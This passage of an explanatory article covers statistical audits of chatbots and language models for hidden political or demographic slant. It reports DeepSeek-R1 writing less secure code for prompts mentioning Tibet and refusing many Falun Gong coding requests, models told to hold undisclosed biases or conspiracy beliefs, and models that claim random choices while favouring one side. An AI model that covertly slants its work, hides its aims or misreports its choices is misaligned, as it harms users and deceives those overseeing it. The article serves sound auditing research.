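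The mix of claims can also distort a count of errors. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, published in June 2025, examines Grok's answers about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which the poster presented as Tel Aviv's. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv airport, and Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

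All those confirmations exaggerated Iran's success, because accepting this video could only produce an error in that direction. A fair bot that accepts some fakes at random will make more errors in favour of whichever side more of the circulating fakes support. To show that Grok favoured Iran, an investigator would also need its answers about comparable fakes that favoured Israel.

### What data would separate the explanations

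The bots agree with professional fact-checkers and crowds about Republican posts, which makes a difference in base rates more likely. But this agreement can't settle whether base rates differ if the human checkers chose their claims in a similar way or shared the bots' slant. Each of the main explanations would produce a gap in the existing record, but three further comparisons could distinguish them.

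| Cause of the gap | Rejections in a random sample of posts | Wrong rejections of true posts | Same post, author's party switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party posts more falsehoods | gap | no gap | no gap |
| Users choose the parties' posts differently | no gap | no gap | no gap |
| Bot reacts to the author's party | gap | gap | gap |
| Bot is worse on one party's topics or sources | gap | gap | no gap |

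For the first comparison, researchers would draw posts at random from each party's accounts instead of relying on users' choices. For the second, they would need verdicts from a source other than the bots. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* cites experiments in which even small groups of raters, balanced between the parties, were nearly as accurate as professionals. The raters should not see who wrote each post. By the sample-size formula, they might have to rate more than 1,000 true posts per party.

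The third comparison uses paired prompts, so researchers don't need to know the correct verdicts. But it detects only a reaction to the party's name. A bot might treat the names alike and still reject more of one party's true claims because it relies on sources that cover that party's concerns badly. A gap in wrong rejections could also mean that one party's true claims are harder to verify, so researchers should match the claims for difficulty before calling the gap a slant.

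### What changes when users know which bot answered

The February version of Renault and colleagues' study includes a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When the researchers named the bot, responses divided along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

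Some participants therefore had an opinion of Grok that did not come from the verdicts they saw. That opinion could make them more or less willing to call Grok slanted, whatever errors it made. It would not necessarily make them better at recognising a slant, and the experiment did not test whether it did, because it did not compare slanted verdicts with fair ones.

The people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. If users mostly check answers they dislike, as the interviews with chatbot users suggest, they would be less likely to notice a Republican slant in Grok or a Democratic one in Perplexity than a slant the other way.

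Users seem to have a good idea of how often Grok judges the claims it checks to be true. When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults to estimate this, the median answer was between 45% and 54%, which matches the real figure. But someone could know this figure without knowing whether Grok's wrong verdicts tend to favour one party.

### Who sees the answers

Grok's public replies on X attract little attention, so other users have little chance to catch errors that the person who asked missed. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply had no likes, reposts or replies. Almost 80% of requests were replies in existing threads, where casual readers are unlikely to find the answers.

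Grok's answers often give readers little to check. In Wack and Warren's collection, 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Readers who suspect a mistake in an answer without a named source or link have to look for the evidence themselves.

Community Notes could provide an independent check, but they are rare and slow. Only 3.3% of the posts in the collection displayed a note. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which typically replied within a minute.

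The displayed notes also can't show when Grok rejects a true post, only when it accepts a false one. X displays notes that call a post misleading but never those that call it accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes defending posts that users had asked Grok about, and X displayed none of them. If Grok rejected one party's true posts more often than the other's, the displayed notes would not reveal it.

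Notes can expose only a few of Grok's errors. Grok rated 19,042 posts true or false, and about 9,800 of them true. Roughly 160 of those 9,800 displayed a note calling the post misleading, but more than a third of such notes objected to framing, context or details without disputing the central claim. That leaves about 100 notes that directly contradict Grok, and some of those may be wrong. Even if all 100 marked errors by Grok and the errors split 60 to 40 between the parties, the difference would fall just short of statistical significance.

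This independent check may be getting weaker. In a study described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings on Community Notes all fell below forecast in the three months after Grok's launch on X. The forecast was based on the three months before the launch. AI systems have also been writing notes since September 2025, and their share of the notes that volunteers rated helpful rose from 11% in December to about 18% in early January. If these systems learned the same slant as Grok, they would tend to miss the errors that slant causes.

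## Auditing language models for a slant among ordinary errors

The public record of a fact-checking bot contains only the questions that users chose to ask. An auditor can instead write the questions and give a model the same claim twice, changing only the party of the politician it is attributed to. The share of false claims is then the same for both parties, so a difference in verdicts can't come from one party being less honest.

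### How an audit works

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the fact-checking chatbot treats parties A and B alike. Before collecting any answers, the auditor writes down the comparison, the number of answers to collect and the result that would count as a slant, to avoid mistaking a chance pattern for a slant. The test should still be two-sided, so that it can detect a slant towards either party.

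The auditor then writes pairs of prompts, such as one asking whether a party A senator was right that unemployment fell last year and another asking the same about a party B senator. The claims should sound plausible from either party, since an unlikely speaker is another reason for doubt. The auditor sends each prompt in a separate conversation, usually several times, with the settings that ordinary users get.

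Before grading begins, the auditor removes the party names and shuffles the answers, because a grader who knows which party the prompt named might judge the answer more harshly.

The last step is to compare the results for the two parties. Suppose the auditor tests 2,000 true claims, once for each party. The chatbot accepts both versions of 1,760 claims, rejects both versions of 120, rejects only the party B version of 75 and rejects only the party A version of 45. The 120 claims that it rejects under both names drop out, and the sign test on the rest gives

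z = (75 − 45) / √(75 + 45) = 2.7,

which is significant. Statisticians call this use of the sign test McNemar's test. If the grades are scores instead of simple verdicts, the auditor can calculate the average difference between the parties, swap the party labels at random within each pair thousands of times, and see how often chance produces a difference as large.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied McNemar's test to loan decisions by Claude Sonnet 4. They changed one sentence about the applicant's religion in 2,500 applications, and the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often. Their figures imply that the two versions of an application received different decisions in about 350 pairs, with roughly 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 the majority one. More than a third of the differences went against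 the slant, so nobody could have established the slant from a handful of pairs.

Paired prompts detect only a model's reaction to the name or group that differs between them, so the auditor also needs matched sets of claims that each party really makes.

### Repeated answers and different prompts

A model's answers vary when someone repeats a prompt, and its slant can vary from one claim to another. If an auditor tests P pairs and repeats each K times, the standard error of the average gap between the parties is

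√[(V_pairs + V_answers / K) / P].

V_pairs is the variance of the model's true gap across claims, and V_answers is the chance variance of a single comparison between two answers.

Suppose the true average gap is five percentage points, V_pairs is 0.0225 (a standard deviation of 15 points) and V_answers is 0.2. The auditor can afford 4,000 answers, enough for 2,000 comparisons:

| Different pairs | Repetitions of each | Standard error | Expected z |
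|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.1 points | 4.7 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.5 points | 3.4 |
| 20 | 100 | 3.5 points | 1.4 |

With a budget of 2,000 comparisons, the auditor will almost certainly detect the slant by using 2,000 claims once each, and will probably miss it by using 20 claims repeatedly. An auditor who treated the 2,000 comparisons from 20 claims as independent would wrongly calculate the smallest standard error in the table, and might announce a slant that existed only in those 20 claims. Repetition is still useful when verified claims are scarce, and a few repetitions of each prompt also let the auditor estimate the two variances separately.

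*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of variation between prompts. The researchers studied Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. One puzzle asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The first must be at least as likely as the second. Jev answered the well-known version correctly all 500 times and an adapted version wrongly all 500 times. Either result would look conclusive on its own. The researchers then wrote 30 more versions and collected 500 answers to each. Overall, 54% of these answers were wrong, but Jev was always wrong on nine versions and always right on eleven.

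### Testing for a change

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a test that doesn't require the auditor to name the direction of a slant. The test checks whether a model's answers have changed since an earlier date, which could happen if the provider rewrote the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation.

The auditor puts the same questions to the model several times on both dates. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each date and measures how similar the two averages are. To estimate how much difference random variation alone would produce, it shuffles the answers to each question between the dates and recalculates the similarity, many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles make the averages at least as dissimilar as the original averages, the test reports a change.

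Kröger and Barkett simulated changes by giving models a neutral system prompt and then a biased one. Some biased prompts gave the model a religious belief. Others gave it a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention this, and the test questions concerned politics in general. They also added a conservative Christian outlook to the system prompt that xAI published for Grok 4. The table combines their results for four models.

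| Change to the system prompt | Changes detected | False alarms when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Unstated conspiracy belief | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Christian outlook added to Grok 4's prompt | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These are impressive results, particularly for beliefs that the model was not supposed to mention. But the changes affected the model's whole outlook, and all 37 Grok detections involved the same altered prompt. A provider that made a model slightly more sceptical of one party would change its answers much less, so an audit would need more answers to detect the change.

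The test also doesn't identify what has changed. Kröger and Barkett note that even a typing error in a system prompt can trigger it, so someone still has to read the answers and decide whether they are slanted. An auditor who ran the test every week at the 5% level would get two or three false alarms a year from a model that never changed. A slant already present on the first date would not count as a change.

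### Finding biases planted on purpose

The best way to check an audit is to run it on a model with a known slant. Arcuschin and colleagues did this for an automatic audit of decisions about jobs, loans and university places. Their program selects 30 applications and uses a language model to suggest features that might sway the decision, such as the applicant's sex or a formal writing style. For each feature, it writes two versions of many other applications, one with more of the feature and one with less, and compares the decisions using McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. It keeps only features that the audited model's written reasoning rarely cites, because the researchers were looking for unstated influences.

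They planted biases by instructing Google's Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour each of 20 features, either openly or without saying so. The program found 34 of the 40 undisclosed biases, or 85%, and got the direction of all 34 right. It also correctly set aside all 40 biases that the model disclosed. With only 40 cases, the true detection rate for undisclosed biases could be anywhere from about 70% to 94%.

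The six misses occurred because the part of the program that reads the model's reasoning misclassified ordinary financial language as an admission of bias, not because of random error. The planted biases were evidently strong enough for the statistical test, so the 85% is weak evidence of how often the program would find a weak slant among many random errors. The biases it found in unaltered models were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, and it did not find all of them in every run. In five runs on loan decisions by a smaller Gemma model, it detected a gender bias every time but a preference for proficient English only four times.

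In the unaltered models, all 22 gender effects favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic effects favoured minority applicants. A one-sided test for discrimination against women or minorities would have missed these effects, which is why a two-sided test matters. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the apparent direction could partly reflect other differences between the applications, such as an association between female names and certain occupations.

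### Answers that look random or unchanged

Some models state that they are choosing at random when they are not. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, made ten models choose between two options without enough information to justify either. One set of questions asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have made a toxic statement. The researchers asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders. A model choosing at random would pick the same sex both times in half the cases. When both answers mentioned randomness, nine of the ten models picked the same sex both times in at least 80% of cases.

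The researchers found these answers by keyword search, which can misclassify some, so they also ran a version that told the models to answer at random. All ten still blamed men more often. Llama 3.1 70B blamed men about 96% of the time, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was closer to an even split, at about 58%. A lopsided "random" choice need not reflect an opinion about men, just as GPT-4o's tendency to pick the digit 7 doesn't reflect an opinion about numbers. It is a slant whatever the cause, and an auditor who accepted the models' descriptions of their choices as random would have recorded it as random error.

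The size of the slant also depended on the form of the question. When Marcuzzi and colleagues asked about each sex separately, the models' answers for the two sexes usually differed by no more than about ten percentage points on three of the five sets of questions. The slant was much stronger when the models had to choose between the sexes. Paired prompts cover each side separately, so an auditor should add direct comparisons if users are likely to ask for them.

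A slant can also affect a model's probabilities without affecting its choices. Jev always chooses the option it gives the highest probability. In one of Imperatrice and colleagues' scenarios, describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability of the risky option by 34 percentage points on average. Yet Jev chose the safe option in 985 of 1,000 responses, so an audit of its choices would have found almost no effect.

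This matters when software acts on the probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model's top answer has a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though the top answer stays the same.

A more sensitive measure doesn't always reveal a slant. In an adapted scenario, describing outcomes as losses lowered the probability of the risky option by 11 points, the opposite of the effect in the original scenario, so that effect was not a general leaning towards risk. Imperatrice and colleagues also had Jev suggest opening prices for car buyers, using 125 names from six ethnic and gender groups. They calculated each group's average price from Jev's probabilities, using 25,000 responses. The groups' averages differed by no more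 than about $20, on a scale that covered $2,145.

### When typing errors look like bias

An audit of thousands of long answers usually needs an AI judge, and random errors in the text can mislead it. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (*When Noise Fabricates Bias*, 2026) collected 3,822 answers to questions that invited a stereotype about one of two named people. One question might ask which of two tired employees lacked stamina. Four AI judges classified each answer as favoring one person or neither. The researchers then added typing errors to more than a quarter of the words and had the judges classify the answers again.

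| Judge | Changed from neutral to taking a side | Changed from taking a side to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

The weakest judge, Llama, changed its verdict on about 11% of the answers it had originally called neutral. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must understand a whole passage to see that it is neutral, while a readable fragment can be enough to suggest a side. The 3,822 answers came from only 42 basic questions, so they were not independent. But when the researchers mixed typing errors with other kinds of noise and counted by question, Llama falsely reported bias more often than it missed it in 41 of the 42.

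Random error in the text therefore makes a weak judge report more bias, whether or not the text has any. If the false reports fall evenly on the two sides, they dilute a real slant like any other grading mistake. Ryu and colleagues did not check whether the false reports followed the stereotypes, so we can't tell from their results how evenly such reports would fall.

A false slant could also arise if one side's answers contained more typing errors. For example, a chatbot that quotes the posts it checks will reproduce their spelling. An auditor can test for this by correcting the spelling in a sample of answers and checking whether the judge's verdicts change. A stronger judge also helps, since few of GPT-5.4's verdicts changed, and those that did were split almost equally between the two directions.

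### What an average score can miss

AI companies publish tests of their own models' political balance. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In one pair, for example, one request is to argue for the Democrats' health policies and the other is to argue for the Republicans'. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94% for even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

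More recent models appear to score even higher. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website, reports that Anthropic announced scores of 99% for three Claude 5.5 models in October 2026. The site could not find the number of pairs, the judge or the margin of error behind these scores. In its own small test, a judge from outside Anthropic rated two of these models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm 99%, because even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of 90%.

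A high average can hide a slant. If Anthropic's score is the share of pairs the judge considers even-handed, a score of 95% leaves about 68 uneven pairs. A model that favoured each side in 34 of them would get the same score as one that favoured the same side in all 68. The first model has only random error, while the second has a slant that a direction count would easily detect (z = 8.2). Publishing how many times the model favoured each side in the uneven pairs would distinguish the two cases.

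The average can also hide problems with particular topics. Each topic has nine pairs on average, so a model could fail every pair on seven topics and still score 95%. Those seven might include the main issues in an election. Anthropic acknowledges that it gave every pair equal weight, and that an ideal test might give more weight to the topics that matter most to the public.

Anthropic checked its judge against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. The six models' scores average about 90%, and two judges who each passed that share of the pairs at random would agree about 81% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

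OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The questions on each topic are worded in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 for faults such as stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side or amplifying the user's views. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which averaged 0.138.

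These scores measure how severe the bias is but not which way it leans. A model that always leans left and a model that agrees with every user could receive the same average, although only the first favours one side overall. OpenAI did report that strongly worded liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. That comparison is more useful than the overall average, but it doesn't show how many answers leaned each way.

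OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those, a hundred times the published rate, could show bias without contradicting the estimate.

Neither company's test counts factual errors by the side they favour, so neither would detect a chatbot that sounds balanced but whose mistakes favour one side. OpenAI also tested without web search, which a fact-checking bot relies on for much of its evidence.

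### Flawed code for politically sensitive users

A slant can also affect work with no political content. AI researchers call a model misaligned if its behaviour serves aims that its developers or users did not intend. When the misalignment is subtle, each bad output may look like an ordinary mistake, and the only sign is that such mistakes are more common where they serve a particular aim.

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike looked for this kind of pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt. One version added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a detail irrelevant to the task. The researchers ran every combination five times, for a total of 250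 requests per version, and an AI judge rated the security of each program.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the system prompt mentioned no organisation or place, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned a control system in Tibet. A programmer in Tibet who found a flaw would have no reason to suspect a slant, because nearly one program in five is flawed even when the prompt doesn't mention Tibet, and the programmer would never see the code that the model writes for other people.

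Detecting a difference between 19% and 27.2% with 80% power takes about 410 programs per condition. Detecting the same gap between 1% and 9.2% would take about 110. The higher rate of ordinary flaws therefore nearly quadruples the number of programs needed to detect the extra ones.

With 250 programs in each condition, the power is only about 59%. CrowdStrike reports that several politically sensitive phrases had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't give the test results or mention a correction for multiple comparisons. If the 250 programs were independent, the Tibet example would have a z of 2.2, below the threshold of about 3.5 after a Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons with the baseline. If CrowdStrike chose the example because its effect was large, 27.2% is probably too high.

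Other features of the test make the finding more credible. The tasks were the same in every condition, so a paired analysis could remove differences in difficulty between tasks. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, all subjects on which the Chinese government is known to be sensitive, each made the code less secure. Combining the results for related phrases would also provide a larger sample. CrowdStrike has better evidence for the direction of the slant than for its exact size.

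The judge agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85 programs. If it was equally likely to err in either direction, the true rates would be about 12% and 22%, and the real gap would be ten points instead of eight. But a program can contain clues to its intended user, such as a website's name. A judge influenced by those clues would distort the comparison, so an auditor should remove them before grading.

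Refusals also complicate an audit. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, which left fewer programs to grade and perhaps an unrepresentative set of tasks. An auditor should count refusals separately instead of dropping them.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line could have led it to associate the groups' names with something bad, which then affected its programming. Researchers call such harmful side effects "emergent misalignment". CrowdStrike did not test this explanation, but the audit would work the same way whatever the cause.

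### Not knowing which slant to look for

CrowdStrike's researchers knew where to look for the political biases they studied, which they write were "to some extent, … easy to anticipate and thus prove". Auditing a model for unintended aims is difficult mainly because nobody may have thought of the right comparison. People, like the participants in Jakob and colleagues' placement experiment, are poor at noticing patterns they don't expect, and ordinary records are little help.

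Suppose a company has 100,000 programs that a model wrote for its customers, 100 of them for control systems in Tibet. At CrowdStrike's rates, about 27 of those 100 would have serious flaws, instead of the 19 expected. The eight extra flawed programs would be hard to notice among about 19,000 others. Even sorting the flawed programs by country would give only weak evidence, and similar excesses would appear elsewhere by chance.

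An auditor can do better by generating a long list of possible slants and testing each one with new prompts. With 1,000 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for z to about 4.06, which roughly triples the number of cases each comparison needs. Most of the work comes from the number of comparisons rather than the correction. To detect a gap like DeepSeek-R1's with 80% power, an auditor with a very large baseline sample would need about 700 programs for each phrase, or 700,000 in all.

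The auditor could use fewer programs by screening the phrases first. This would mean generating 250 programs for each of the 1,000 phrases and keeping the phrases that differ from the baseline at the ordinary 5% level. A phrase with a gap like DeepSeek-R1's would have an 83% chance of passing, and about 50 harmless phrases would pass by chance. Testing each remaining phrase on 1,000 new programs would eliminate nearly all the harmless ones. The whole audit would take about 300,000 programs and have about the same power as the larger one.

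Arcuschin and colleagues' program lists the features to test as well as running the tests. It suggested features that earlier researchers had not tested by hand, including fluency in Spanish, which one model favoured in applicants for a job that did not require it. But the program can find only the biases that its language model proposes. The researchers suggest adding ideas from human experts, who could know, for example, which groups a government is likely to censor. If the auditor's language model and the audited one learned from similar text, they might miss the same things, though Arcuschin and colleagues did not test this.

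Kröger and Barkett's test doesn't require a list of suspected slants, but it does require answers from before the slant appeared. If DeepSeek-R1 has written worse code for Tibet since its release, an auditor has no earlier version of R1 to compare it with. The auditor could use another company's model, but the two models would differ in many harmless ways, and the test would detect a difference without showing which differences mattered.
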